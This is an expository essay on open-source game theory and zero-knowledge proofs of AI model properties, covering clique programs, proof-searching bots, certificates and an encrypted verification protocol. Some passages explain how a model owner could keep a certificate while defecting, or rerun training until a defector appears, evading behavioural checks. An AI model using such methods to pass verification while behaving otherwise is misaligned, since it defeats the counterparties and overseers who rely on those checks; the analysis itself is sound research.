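# Zero-knowledge proofs of model properties as an alternative to proving model identity

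## Payoffs that depend on which program a player is

A zero-knowledge proof of a model property is a cryptographic proof that lets the owner of an AI model convince an outsider that the model meets a stated condition, without revealing the model. The condition may concern what the model does (it answers at least 90% of the questions on a test correctly) or how its developers built it (they left a certain archive out of the training data). Cryptographers developed the idea of zero-knowledge proofs in the 1980s, and people began applying it to machine learning much later.

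Such proofs could help a player decide whom to trust. Some strategic situations reward a player for being a particular program. A program may cooperate only with an exact copy of itself, or a company may let its systems deal only with a model whose weights (the numbers that determine its responses) match a file the company has already examined. Both are identity tests, which check that the other player is one exact program or set of weights. A property test checks that the other player meets a stated condition, which many different programs could satisfy. Identity tests are simpler, and game theorists have known for decades what they can achieve in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

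### The dilemma

Two players each choose, once and without knowing the other's choice, to cooperate or to defect. Each cell gives player 1's payoff first.

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Player 1 defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting earns more whatever the other player does. It earns 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector, so game theorists say that defection strictly dominates cooperation. The same reasoning applies to both players, so both defect and get 1 each when they could have had 3. The exact numbers matter little here, because *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) defines the dilemma by the ordering T > R > P > S, which in this table is 5 > 3 > 1 > 0.

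Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, adds two more arguments for defecting. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices from which neither player gains by switching alone, and defecting has the better worst case. But Howard takes seriously Anatol Rapoport's 1966 argument for cooperating. If both players are fully rational and know this about each other, each can expect the other to reach the same answer, as two good students do when they work the same sum. Only the matching outcomes are then possible, and mutual cooperation gives each player 3, while mutual defection gives each 1.

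The weak point is how a player could know that the other reasons the same way. Howard avoids the question by replacing the rational players with computer programs, each given the other's code as input.

### Programs that read each other

In a program game, each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before acting, and the programs' outputs are the players' moves. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs from which neither player gains by switching alone. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) builds the idea on John von Neumann's observation that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read and compare.

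The clique program needs nothing more than that. It compares the other program's text with its own, cooperates if the two are the same, and defects otherwise. Suppose both players submit it. The texts match, both programs cooperate, and each player gets 3. Now let one player switch to any other program at all, however clever. The texts no longer match, so the clique program defects, and the player who switched gets 1 at best and 0 at worst. Nobody can collect the 5 except from a cooperator, and the clique program cooperates with only one text, which cooperates back. So mutual cooperation is an equilibrium of a game that the players play once, with no reputation at stake and no court to enforce a deal. (Mutual defection is still an equilibrium too. If the other player submits a program that always defects, nothing does better than defecting.)

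R. Preston McAfee had the same idea in an unpublished 1984 article, which Howard discovered just as the 1988 paper was going to print. Tennenholtz described it again in 2004. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) gave the program its name, CliqueBot.

Howard shows how a program can check whether another program's text matches its own without containing a full copy of itself, which would have to contain another copy, and so on without end. The program has two halves. The first half gives instructions to check that the other text begins with the passage quoted below, and that the rest of it is the same passage in quotation marks. The second half is that passage, in quotation marks. Howard gives a working version in 37 lines of BASIC.

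Howard also imagines a tournament between five copies of the clique program and five programs that always defect, where each program plays every other once. With the payoffs above, each defector earns 1 in each of its nine games, for a total of 9. Each clique program also earns 1 against each of the five defectors, but it earns 3 against each of the other four copies, for a total of 17.

Tennenholtz proves more generally that exact matching can sustain any outcome that gives each player at least what the others could hold that player down to, which in this game is 1. Suppose player 1 always cooperates and player 2 cooperates half the time, so that on average player 1 gets 1.5 and player 2 gets 4. A single program text can assign these roles and defect against anyone who submits a different text. Neither player then gains by switching programs, because a player who switches gets at most 1.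 An identity test can therefore enforce bad agreements as well as good ones.

The clique program's weakness is that it compares text. If one variable is renamed, any programmer would call the result the same program, but the original and the renamed copy defect against each other, and each gets 1. If the ten players in Howard's tournament all submitted the same clique program, each would earn 27. If five of them used the renamed version, each player would earn 17, and if every player wrote a slightly different version, each would earn 9, the same as ten unconditional defectors. Howard noted in 1988 that a few extra spaces are enough to cause this, and remarked that hostility across minute differences is "scarcely unknown in the real world". Barasz and colleagues compare a population of such programs to a war between incompatible cliques. Oesterheld's *A Note on the Compatibility of Different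 Robust Program Equilibria of the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2022) examines four more robust designs, three of which search for proofs about what the opponent will do. With suitable settings, all four cooperate with one another, but the clique program cooperates with none of them.

People have tried to loosen the test without abandoning it. Barasz and colleagues consider giving the program a list of acceptable texts, but object that someone would have to work out in advance which texts belong on it. Nakayama, an economist at Keio University, defines a program that recognises a family of similar programs as its kin. Howard suggests comparing only the subroutine each program uses for this game, so that programs that differ elsewhere could still cooperate. This is partway to a property test, since many programs could share the subroutine, but it still requires the subroutine's code to match letter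 for letter.

### From program texts to model weights

Game theorists use "program" broadly. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) covers both software and companies that read each other's bylaws, and Duclaux and colleagues say that model weights can serve as programs.

For weights, the practical way to compare program text is to compare weight hashes. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string (256 bits for the widely used SHA-256), and nobody knows a feasible way to find two different files with the same string. Two parties can therefore compare hashes without revealing their weights. But anyone can copy a hash, so a match does not establish that the model answering your messages is the one that produced it. Hardware attestation partly solves this problem. A processor holding a secret key from its manufacturer hashes the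 code and weights loaded into it and signs the result, and an outsider checks the signature against the manufacturer's public key. If the chip and its maker are trustworthy, the outsider then knows which file is running, but knows nothing about how the model behaves unless somebody has studied that file.

The clique program's weakness fully applies here. Swapping two neurons in a network's hidden layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves the function it computes unchanged but gives the file a completely different hash. Rounding the weights so that the model takes fewer resources to run also changes the hash, though the answers may hardly change. Two models trained separately by different companies will always fail the comparison, however cooperative they are.

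Matching weight hashes also don't guarantee that two players are the same program. Howard treats any stored data that a program uses as part of the program, so a player with different memories is a different type of player. By that standard, the weights are only part of the player. Two copies of one model with different standing instructions could pass a comparison of weight hashes and then make different moves.

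### Fair and unfair problems

Some decision theorists have a different objection, which would hold even if nobody renamed variables. It comes from the case where a player knows it is facing its own copy.

In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) consider a single Prisoner's Dilemma between two identical deterministic agents. Causal decision theory, which tells an agent to weigh only what its action causes, treats the copy's move as a fixed unknown. If the copy cooperates with probability p, then with the payoffs above, cooperating has an expected payoff of 3p and defecting has one of 5p + (1 − p), or 4p + 1. Defecting is better for every p, and many decision theorists accept this conclusion. Soares and Fallenstein reject it because identical programs cannot do different things. Both agents must get 3 or both must get 1, so the agent should cooperate.

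The argument does not require the opponent to be a perfect copy. If the opponent makes the same move as the agent 90% of the time and the opposite move otherwise, cooperating has an expected payoff of 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, and defecting has an expected payoff of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4. With these payoffs, cooperating is better whenever the moves match more than five times in seven. Being the same program matters in this argument only because it makes the moves match, so anything else that made them match would work as well.

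Yudkowsky (2017), in *Fair problem class*, calls a class of problems fair when an agent's payoff depends only on its choices and policies, and not directly on its algorithm. A problem that pays $10 to any agent that chooses X is fair, but it would be unfair to pay only agents that choose X because they pick whatever comes first in the alphabet, since an agent that chose X for the money would get nothing. A problem can still be fair when a predictor reads the agent's code, provided that the payoff depends only on the choice the predictor foresees.

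The notion of a fair problem matters to people who want to rank decision theories. Functional decision theory tells an agent to choose as though it were fixing the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure runs. Its defenders say that it matches or beats its rivals on fair problems. No theory could do this on every unfair problem, because for any theory, someone can invent a problem in which agents are penalized for following it.

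The clique program, A, poses an unfair problem in this sense. A second program, B, stores a copy of A's text and cooperates if and only if the opponent's text equals that copy. A and B make the same move against every opponent, so they have the same policy. But against A, a player who submits A earns 3, while a player who submits B earns 0, because B cooperates and A defects when the texts differ. Similarly, a marketplace that admits only models with a certain weight hash rejects a network whose owner has swapped two neurons, even though the network still computes the same function.

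Fairness is a condition on the problems people use to compare decision theories, so it doesn't oblige a bank choosing a model to ignore identity. The bank may have very good reasons to want one exact file. If its staff have used a model for a year and know its faults, a matching hash means that what they learned still applies, including about behaviour nobody would have thought to write into a list of conditions.

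Identity is also hard to fake. Howard discusses the green-beard effect from evolutionary biology, in which a gene gives its carriers a visible label and makes them kind to others who bear the label. Mutants that have the label without the kindness can exploit everyone else. When the label is the gene itself, as with the clique program, no such mutant can exist. Checking whether two programs are identical is quick and always finishes, whereas two programs that each simulate the other before moving can loop forever.

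In these examples, identity serves as evidence about conduct. The bank wants a particular file because it knows how that file behaves, but it might be able to get such evidence another way. No proof of good behaviour would satisfy a counterparty that wants the particular file for its own sake, such as the rightful owner of a stolen model.

### Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs

Other evidence is easy to get if the owner is willing to publish the weights, and two tools from cryptography help in the harder case where the owner isn't.

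A commitment is a short string that fixes a hidden value, so its owner can't change the value later and doesn't have to reveal it. Suppose a player wants to choose a move, C or D, today and reveal it tomorrow. Publishing a hash of the letter would reveal the move, because anyone can hash both letters and compare. Instead, the player hashes the letter together with a long random number and publishes the result. Nobody else can work out the letter from this string, and the player can't find another letter and number that produce it. An owner can commit to a file of model weights in the same way. A plain hash of the weights also fixes the file, but anyone with a copy can recognise the model from the hash. Including a random number prevents this.

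A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing anything else about the data. The prover knows the data, and the verifier checks the proof. A common illustration uses two balls that are identical except that one is red and the other is green, and a friend who cannot tell red from green and suspects that the balls are the same. The friend holds one ball in each hand, puts both hands behind their back, either swaps the balls or doesn't, and shows them again. You say whether the friend swapped them, and the two of you repeat this, say, twenty times.

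If the balls differ in colour, you are right every time and convince your friend. This property is called completeness, meaning that an honest prover can convince a verifier of a true statement. If the balls are the same colour, you can only guess, and the chance of guessing right twenty times in a row is one in 1,048,576. Soundness is the guarantee that a verifier accepts a false statement only with negligible probability, and your friend can make that probability as small as they like by adding rounds.

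The third guarantee, zero knowledge, means that the friend learns nothing beyond the fact in dispute, not even which ball is red. The friend knew before each answer whether a swap had taken place, and so could have written out the full list of correct answers alone. Seeing those answers therefore gives the friend no other information.

The difference in colour is a property of the pair. A blue ball and a yellow one would also have passed, and the friend ends up sure that the pair has the property without knowing which pair it is. Replacing the balls with a commitment to a model's weights, and the difference in colour with a condition on the model, gives a certificate, which is a zero-knowledge proof that the model behind a given commitment has a stated property.

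Requiring an exact match sustains cooperation because only one program text passes, and that program cooperates. A certificate could also admit a renamed copy, or a rival company's model that nobody outside the company has seen. But it can sustain cooperation only if no player can earn a certificate, defect anyway and collect the payoff of 5. Is there a property that rules this out and that an owner can prove about a hidden model?

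## Choosing a property that can replace identity

Many properties that an owner could prove about a model would not stop it from defecting. Suppose a company proves that its hidden model answers 90% of a mathematics test correctly, and a counterparty cooperates with any model that has such a certificate. The company's model can defect and collect 5, leaving the counterparty with 0. The certificate remains valid because defecting does not affect the model's test score.

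Duclaux and colleagues give a general condition for this kind of failure. They study program games in which each player sees only part of the other's program.

### Changes that the other player cannot see

When one program reads another's full text, it can detect any change to that text. To model less complete information, Duclaux and colleagues use a transparency map, a rule that fixes the belief one player's program receives as input for each program the other player might submit. A belief is a list of possible programs with a probability for each. If the map always puts probability 1 on the program the opponent submitted, the game is an ordinary program game. If the map returns the same belief for every program, the input carries no information, and choosing a program amounts to choosing a move. A certificate lies between these extremes because it rules out every program that lacks the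 property but does not distinguish between the programs that have it.

A player has undetectable deviations if they can always change their program's move without changing what the opponent's program receives. More exactly, for any program the player might submit, any input it might receive, and any move, there must be another program that plays that move on that input and looks the same to the opponent's program.

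Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players have undetectable deviations, the outcomes of the pure program equilibria are exactly the pure Nash equilibria of the original game. A program equilibrium is pure if neither player chooses a program at random. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only such outcome is mutual defection.

The proof starts with any equilibrium pair of programs, in which player 1's program plays *a* and player 2's plays *b*. Suppose some other move, *x*, would earn player 1 more against *b*. Because player 1 has undetectable deviations, there is a program that looks the same to player 2 and plays *x* on the input that player 1's program receives. If player 1 switched to it, player 2's program would receive the same input as before and still play *b*, so player 1 would be better off. This contradicts the equilibrium, so *a* must be a best reply to *b*. The same argument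 shows that *b* is a best reply to *a*. Conversely, players can reproduce any Nash equilibrium of the original game by submitting programs that ignore their input.

For every cooperative model that holds the mathematics certificate, there is presumably another with the same scores that defects, and stronger cryptography can't fix this.

Duclaux and colleagues compare their theorem to a 1979 result by the economist Bengt Holmström, who showed that an extra signal can improve a contract only if it adds information about what the worker did. A certificate must also provide information about the move.

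### A certificate worth one bit

One bit about the opponent can be enough to replace identity. Suppose that each program in the Prisoner's Dilemma receives a bit that is 1 if its opponent holds a certificate and 0 if it doesn't. A program holds a certificate if and only if it outputs C when its bit is 1. Let p(b) be a program's output when its bit is b. Since p(0) and p(1) can each be only C or D, programs can behave in only four ways, however much their code differs.

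| Behaviour | p(1) | p(0) | Holds a certificate | Payoff against a reciprocator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reciprocator | C | D | Yes | 3 |
| Unconditional cooperator | C | C | Yes | 3 |
| Unconditional defector | D | D | No | 1 |
| Contrarian | D | C | No | 1 |

When two reciprocators meet, each holds a certificate, so each receives a 1, outputs C and gets a payoff of 3. To exploit the other, a player would have to switch to a program that outputs D on receiving a 1, and no such program can hold a certificate. The reciprocator would then receive a 0 and defect, and the player who switched would get a payoff of 1 instead of 3. So mutual cooperation is an equilibrium.

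The two reciprocators may share no code. One could be a three-line script and the other a large neural network that its owner keeps secret. In Howard's tournament, ten players who each write their own reciprocator would earn 27 each, while ten players with differently written clique programs would earn 9 each.

The certificate also leaves a lot hidden. It does not distinguish a reciprocator from an unconditional cooperator, so each certified program has a certified lookalike. The lookalikes all make the same move against a certified opponent, which is what matters here. No certified program outputs D on a 1, so neither player has undetectable deviations.

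The certificate must cover the input that certified programs receive when they meet. Suppose the designers had certified programs for outputting C when the bit is 0. That property also concerns behaviour, and it removes some deviations, since no certified program can output D on a 0. But when two certified programs meet, both receive a 1, and the certificate doesn't limit what they do then. Either owner can switch to a program that outputs D on a 1, keep the certificate and collect 5. Under the theorem, undetectable deviations rule out cooperation, but removing some of them doesn't guarantee it. Duclaux and colleagues make the same point about black-box testing, where a player who sees an opponent's behaviour only on a set of test inputs can't deter deviations on any other input. This is one reason results on test data are weak evidence.

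How reliable the certificate must be depends on the reward for exploiting a cooperator. If a defector can obtain a false certificate with probability q, its expected payoff against a reciprocator is 5q + (1 − q), or 1 + 4q, which exceeds the 3 it would get by cooperating only if q is above one half. If the reward for exploiting a cooperator were 100 instead of 5, the limit would be about 2%. Cryptographic soundness makes q far smaller than either figure, so for stakes like these, almost all the risk comes from choosing the wrong property.

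### Too kind to punish

The unconditional cooperator is certified, and its certificate is accurate. But its owner loses out when it meets an uncertified defector, because it gets a payoff of 0, compared with 1 for a reciprocator.

Unconditional cooperators also harm others by raising the payoff for defecting. In the tournament with five certified programs and five unconditional defectors, if all five certified programs are reciprocators, each earns 17 and each defector earns 9, as with clique programs. Each reciprocator that becomes an unconditional cooperator adds 4 to every defector's total, because the defector gets 5 from it instead of 1. With two unconditional cooperators, defectors earn 17, the same as the reciprocators. With three, defectors earn 21, which is more than the reciprocators earn.

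Such a change could happen easily, because a reciprocator and an unconditional cooperator earn the same when they interact only with certified programs. Nothing stops owners from drifting from reciprocators to unconditional cooperators until there are enough to make defection profitable.

Designers could close the gap with a stricter property, certifying only programs that output C on a 1 and D on a 0. Unconditional cooperators would then lose the certificate, and reciprocators would defect against them. Barasz and colleagues make a similar choice with PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove both that its opponent will cooperate with it and that the opponent would defect against an unconditional defector. They consider it a waste to cooperate with a program that would have cooperated anyway. But the stricter certificate exposes harmless models to defection and requires every holder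 to defect against uncertified programs. A business that wants its model to cooperate with uncertified strangers might reasonably refuse it.

Mutual defection remains an equilibrium under either certificate, as it does with clique programs, so players still have to find the cooperative equilibrium. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) describes experiments with neural networks whose only input is a number measuring how much the two networks differ. Networks that started from random weights and took turns learning the best reply to each other generally ended in mutual defection. The researchers got partial cooperation by first training the networks to cooperate with copies of themselves and defect against random opponents.

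The same paper proves that one bit of information can be enough for cooperation. For any outcome that gives each player at least the payoff the other could hold them down to, some difference measure that takes only the values 0 and 1 makes that outcome an equilibrium. If the measure is constant, the equilibria are those of the original game. In the proof, the measure is 0 only when the opponent has submitted one designated program, so the bit reports the result of an identity test, although one bit could also report the result of a property test.

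Economists had reached related results for players who commit to a "code of conduct", a full description of how they will play and how others should. In *A folk theorem with codes of conduct and communication*, Block and Levine give each player a private signal about the others' codes. They show that if the players can send public messages, a wide range of payoffs is possible in equilibrium even when only some players receive informative signals. In *Codes of conduct, private information and repeated games*, they report a similar result for repeated games, even when the signal is weak.

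### How somebody made the model

A behavioural property is a condition on a model's outputs for given inputs. Owners may find it easier to prove a provenance property, which is a condition on the model's history, such as "training procedure S produced these weights".

Suppose that, under that condition, a program in the one-bit game holds a certificate if and only if procedure S produced it. Suppose also that S and other procedures can each produce all four behaviours, depending on the data or instructions the owner supplies. Then every program has a counterpart with the same history and any move its owner likes. Both players have undetectable deviations, so by the theorem only mutual defection is an equilibrium. For example, two S-trained reciprocators cooperate until one owner runs S again with different data, gets a certified defector and receives a payoff of 5. The other owner then does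 the same, and both end up with 1.

The collapse depends on how much freedom S leaves. If S fixes the code, the data and every random choice, the owner has no room to produce a defector, but S then yields only one set of weights, so the certificate is just an identity test. If S leaves some choices open, the owner can repeat the procedure and keep the result they like best. Suppose that one run in a hundred gives a model that defects on a 1. The owner then needs about a hundred runs on average to get such a model. That would be prohibitively expensive for a frontier model, but it may cost very little for a small adjustment to an existing model.

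A provenance certificate can therefore support cooperation when S reliably produces cooperators and searching for exceptions costs more than the exceptions would earn. The certificate does not prove the first condition, so someone has to study the models S produces and conclude that they cooperate, much as a bank's staff study one exact file.

Similarity raises the same difficulty. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) suggest that agents might see that their policies came from the same code base. Whether this deters defection depends on whether the same code base can also yield a defector. Similarity does deter defection in the paper's simplest example, where each program cooperates if the difference it perceives is no more than a threshold. The perceived difference is the gap between the two programs' thresholds plus random noise between 0 and 1. Mutual cooperation gives each program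 3, defecting against a cooperator gives 4, mutual defection gives 1, and cooperating against a defector gives 0. If both thresholds are 1, both programs always cooperate. If one program lowers its threshold to 0.9, it defects 20% of the time, but the gap of 0.1 makes its opponent defect 10% of the time, and its expected payoff falls from 3 to 2.9. These programs differ only in their thresholds, so any difference between them is a difference in conduct, whereas two large models from one code base can differ in far more ways.

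### Which properties are fair

An identity test makes a problem unfair in Yudkowsky's sense, because the payoff depends on a player's algorithm as well as on its choices and policies. A behavioural property removes this dependence, because two programs that give the same output for every input either both have the property or both lack it. The network whose owner swapped two neurons passes whenever the original passes, and a program that perfectly imitates a certified program is certified too.

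A provenance property widens the clique, since many more models can pass than under a weight hash, but it still separates models by kind of algorithm. If two models have identical outputs, and one comes from procedure S and the other from a rival laboratory, only the first holds a certificate, even though no counterparty could tell them apart by their conduct.

Fairness and deterrence are separate requirements. The mathematics certificate is fair, since it depends only on the model's answers, but it deters nobody. The clique program deters every deviation but is unfair. The certificate for outputting C on a 1 meets both requirements, so it is a good example of what to look for.

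Even then, payoffs depend on a little more than behaviour. A model can have the property while its owner lacks the money or the tools to prove it, and a reciprocator will defect against that model. Critch and colleagues describe a similar problem with programs that search for proofs about their opponents. These programs reward only cooperation they can verify, so an opponent with tangled code may cooperate and go unrewarded. Certificates should help, because the owner can see the weights and does the proving, but an owner whose model has an awkward architecture will still spend more on the proof than the owner of an equally well-behaved rival.

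### Programs that prove things about each other

Proof-searching programs are the main alternative to a certificate, and they test a behavioural property directly. DupocBot ("defect unless proof of cooperation") reads the opponent's source code and searches for a proof, at most k characters long, that the opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. As long as the proof system proves only true statements, DupocBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it, so it can't be exploited. Barasz and colleagues studied an earlier version without the length limit, which they called FairBot.

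DupocBot cooperates only if it first proves, within a search limit k, that the other program will cooperate. When it meets its own copy, neither program seems able to go first. Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty members what would happen, and around 95% guessed that both searches would run out and both programs would defect. In fact, both cooperate if k is large enough.

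The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Let P be the statement "DupocBot cooperates with its copy". Given DupocBot's code, if P has a proof within the length limit, the search will find it and DupocBot will cooperate, so P will be true. The proof system can check this reasoning, so it proves "if P has a proof, then P is true". Löb showed that whenever a system proves a statement of that form, it also proves P. A proof of P therefore exists, both searches find it, and both programs cooperate.

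The argument for Löb's theorem can be followed in this case. Logicians can construct a sentence that refers to itself and amounts to "if this sentence has a proof, both programs will cooperate". Suppose the sentence has a proof. Proofs can be checked mechanically, so the system can also prove that the sentence has a proof. Together, these two facts give a proof that both programs will cooperate, and the programs are built to cooperate when such a proof exists. So if the sentence has a proof, both programs cooperate. That is exactly what the sentence states, so this argument proves it, and both programs therefore cooperate.

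The two programs needn't be copies. Let A be "program 1 cooperates with program 2" and B be "program 2 cooperates with program 1". A proof of A makes program 2 cooperate, and a proof of B makes program 1 cooperate. A proof of "A and B" would therefore make both statements true, so by Löb's theorem "A and B" is provable. Barasz and colleagues point out that the programs can be written in different languages and even use different proof systems, within limits.

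Real programs can't search for proofs forever, so *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) proves a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. It also defines a class of programs called G-fair, which cooperate whenever a proof of the opponent's cooperation exists within a limit that grows with the length of the opponent's code. Any two G-fair programs cooperate once their search limits are large enough.

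The same logic can also lead both players to defect. CupodBot cooperates unless it finds a proof that the opponent will defect. Critch and colleagues prove that for large k, two copies of CupodBot defect against each other, even though CupodBot's rule sounds friendlier than DupocBot's, because here the self-fulfilling prediction is defection. They conjectured that DupocBot would defect against CupodBot while CupodBot cooperated, and Duclaux and colleagues have now proved it.

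Proof search also requires the opponent's source code, which the owner of a hidden model wants to withhold. Trying every possible proof in alphabetical order takes time that grows exponentially with the length of the proof, though Critch and colleagues note that the search would end in a fraction of a second if the programs tried the right proof first. Automated provers can already handle small programs. The system in *Proving Your Way to Cooperation* proved 40 of the 45 theorems about the pairings of nine such programs without human help. But Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) warn in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that proving anything about the output of a large neural network may be difficult or impossible.

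They prefer simulation. A simulating program cooperates outright with a small probability, say 10%. Otherwise, it runs the opponent's program and copies its move. If the opponent simulates too, each run has a 10% chance of ending the chain, so the chain lasts ten runs on average. Programs that act the same get the same treatment, whatever their code. But a player must have the opponent's program to run it, so simulation doesn't work for hidden weights either.

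The one-bit certificate avoids the circularity that makes Löb's theorem necessary. DupocBot checks whether its opponent will cooperate with it, and the answer depends on what DupocBot itself does. Whether a program outputs C when its bit is 1 depends on that program alone, so its owner can establish this before meeting any opponent. When two certified programs meet, each receives a 1 because the other holds a certificate, and each then outputs C, as its own certificate guarantees. Neither program has to reason about the other's reasoning. The property refers only to the value of the bit, so it doesn't have to mention certificates.

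The drawback of this simplicity is that players must agree on the property in advance. Suppose that half of the ten players in the tournament recognise one certificate and half recognise another. Each player then earns 17, just as if there were two incompatible cliques. A program can belong to only one clique, because its text can't match two different texts, but it could qualify for both certificates by receiving one bit for each and outputting C whenever either bit is 1. Every certified opponent would then cooperate with it, and it would earn 27.

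### How much a program has to see

Duclaux and colleagues also measured how cooperation changes as programs receive more information. They used eight programs: an unconditional cooperator, an unconditional defector, DupocBot, CupodBot, and four that run the opponent against simple test programs and react to the result. The payoffs were 3 for exploiting a cooperator, 2 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection and −1 for being exploited.

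With full transparency, the equilibrium outcomes included mutual cooperation, mutual defection and a mixed case in which both players cooperated 11 times in 18. The researchers then simulated 1,000 populations with random starting mixtures of programs, in which programs that earned more than average became more common. All 1,000 ended in full cooperation. DupocBot survived in every population, and the unconditional cooperator survived in 962, since nothing in a cooperative population selects against it.

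To model partial transparency, the researchers gave each program a belief that put the most weight on programs resembling its real opponent. Behavioural signals measured resemblance by how often two programs made different moves against the eight programs, and syntactic signals by the number of edits needed to turn one program's code into the other's. Transparency was the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the signal removed, and it ranged from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. Each program worked out which possible opponents it would cooperate with, added up their probabilities, and cooperated if the total reached its caution level.

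The table gives the lowest transparency at which full cooperation was an equilibrium.

| Caution level | Behavioural signals | Syntactic signals |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With behavioural signals and a caution level of 0.8, cooperation appeared abruptly as transparency rose. Every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47 was mutual defection, but at 0.48 there was a fully cooperative equilibrium, and every simulated population reached it. Mutual defection remained an equilibrium throughout. Similar code was the more useful signal for programs that took risks, while similar behaviour was more useful at caution levels of 0.8 and 0.9.

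These thresholds assume one answer to an unsolved problem about the length of certain proofs, on which DupocBot's moves against two of the other programs depend. Under the other answer, full cooperation still appears at high transparency, but at the higher caution levels it also appears in separate ranges at low transparency, so those levels have no single threshold. The players could also choose only from a fixed list of eight programs, whereas a real defector could write a new one designed to resemble a cooperator as closely as possible.

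At a caution level of 1, both kinds of signal had to identify the opponent completely, because anything less left some probability on every program, including the unconditional defector. A certificate can satisfy the same level of caution with much less information. In the one-bit game, if the four behaviours are equally likely, identifying the opponent takes two bits and the certificate supplies one, so transparency is 0.5. With 1,024 equally likely programs, half of them certified, transparency would be 0.1. In both cases, the program facing the certified one can be certain of cooperation, because the certificate excludes every program that would defect against it.

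## Deciding what to reveal and what to hide

Anyone who reads a model's code and weights could misuse them, so many owners will want to prove a few facts about the model and hide the rest.

### Why a program would hide its code

A program that negotiates for its owner may sometimes receive threats. A reputation for refusing to pay is valuable, because people don't bother to threaten someone who never pays. Most owners would still want an exception for enormous threats, such as a plausible threat to destroy the planet unless the owner pays £100. So the program refuses when the threatened damage is below a set limit and pays otherwise.

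An attacker who knows the limit can exploit it. Suppose that preparing a threat costs 1% of the threatened damage, and that the attacker demands £50,000. If the attacker knows the limit is £1 million, a threat of that size costs £10,000 to prepare and brings in £50,000. If the attacker knows only that the limit is equally likely to be £1 million, £2 million and so on up to £10 million, a £1 million threat still costs £10,000, but it works one time in ten and brings in £5,000 on average. A £10 million threat always works but costs £100,000. Every size in between also costs twice what it brings in on average, so the attacker won't threaten the program, even if its limit is really £1 million.

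Other details can be dangerous to reveal too. A program might approximate an ideal decision rule by calculating for a fixed number of steps, and an adversary who knew that number could construct a situation just complicated enough to make the program choose badly. Firms also have ordinary commercial reasons for secrecy. Bamberger, Canetti and colleagues (2023) point out in *Verification Dilemmas in Law and the Promise of Zero-Knowledge Proofs* that firms share proprietary information while negotiating a deal, and if the deal fails, the other side may use it to compete with them.

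### One encrypted answer

In *All of bryjnar's Comments + Replies* on the forum LessWrong, bryjnar explains a protocol meant to let player A convince player B that a program looks trustworthy without revealing anything else about it. The protocol uses fully homomorphic encryption, which lets someone run a calculation on encrypted data without decrypting it. The result is also encrypted, and only the holder of the key can read it.

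1. A encrypts its source code with its own secret key and sends the encrypted code to B.
2. B writes a checking program that outputs 1 if the code looks trustworthy and 0 if it doesn't, and that signs the answer with B's secret key. B runs it on A's encrypted code and gets an encrypted answer, which B can't read.
3. B sends the encrypted answer to A. A decrypts it and makes sure that it contains only a signed 0 or 1, and not, for example, A's entire source code.
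4. A sends the decrypted answer back. A can't forge B's signature, so B knows that the answer came from B's own checking program.

B has to sign the answer inside the encrypted calculation. If B signed the encrypted answer instead, A could decrypt a 0 and report a 1.

The commenter kvas asked what would stop B from running a different check, such as whether A gives in to blackmail. kvas suggested that B could recognise the encrypted answer by comparing it with an encrypted 1 from an earlier run. bryjnar replied that this should fail because good encryption adds fresh randomness each time, but conceded that B doesn't need the comparison. A sees only a 0 or a 1 and can't tell which question it answers, so B can run the blackmail check and A will decrypt the result. Each run gives B one bit of information that B chooses. With ten possible threat limits, B could find A's exact limit in at most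 four runs by asking each time whether it lies in the lower half of the remaining range. bryjnar couldn't think of a way for both players to be sure which program had run.

A zero-knowledge proof avoids this problem because the players agree on the statement before anyone proves it. A runs the calculation on its own machine and sends B only the proof, so B never holds A's code, even in encrypted form. If B asks for a proof that A's limit is below £5 million, A can read the request and refuse. B is also protected because the proof establishes exactly the statement they agreed on.

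In *Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson describes a different solution, in which copies of A and B enter a sealed computing environment and study each other's code for several hours. Each copy may send out a single report (make the deal, don't make it, or maybe), and then the environment deletes everything else. The copies can ask any question, so nobody has to write the property down in advance. But both players must trust the environment completely. bryjnar notes that it might need the players' private keys to sign the reports, and it could do anything with those keys.

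### When refusing gives the answer away

A's freedom to refuse B's request is worth less than it seems, because B can draw conclusions from a refusal. Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) shows that buyers assume any product information a salesman withholds is unfavourable. Grossman (1981) reached the same result independently in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*. Economists call this result unravelling.

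Suppose that three companies sell models that handle 90, 60 and 30 of every 100 customer requests correctly, and that a buyer will pay £1 for each correct answer. If nobody proves anything, the buyer can't tell the models apart and offers each company the average, £60 per 100 requests. The owner of the best model can do better by proving its score and charging £90. The buyer then knows that the other two models average 45, and offers £45 for each. The owner of the middle model now gains by proving its score and charging £60. The buyer can then work out that the last model scores 30, and offers £30 for it, even though its owner has proved nothing.

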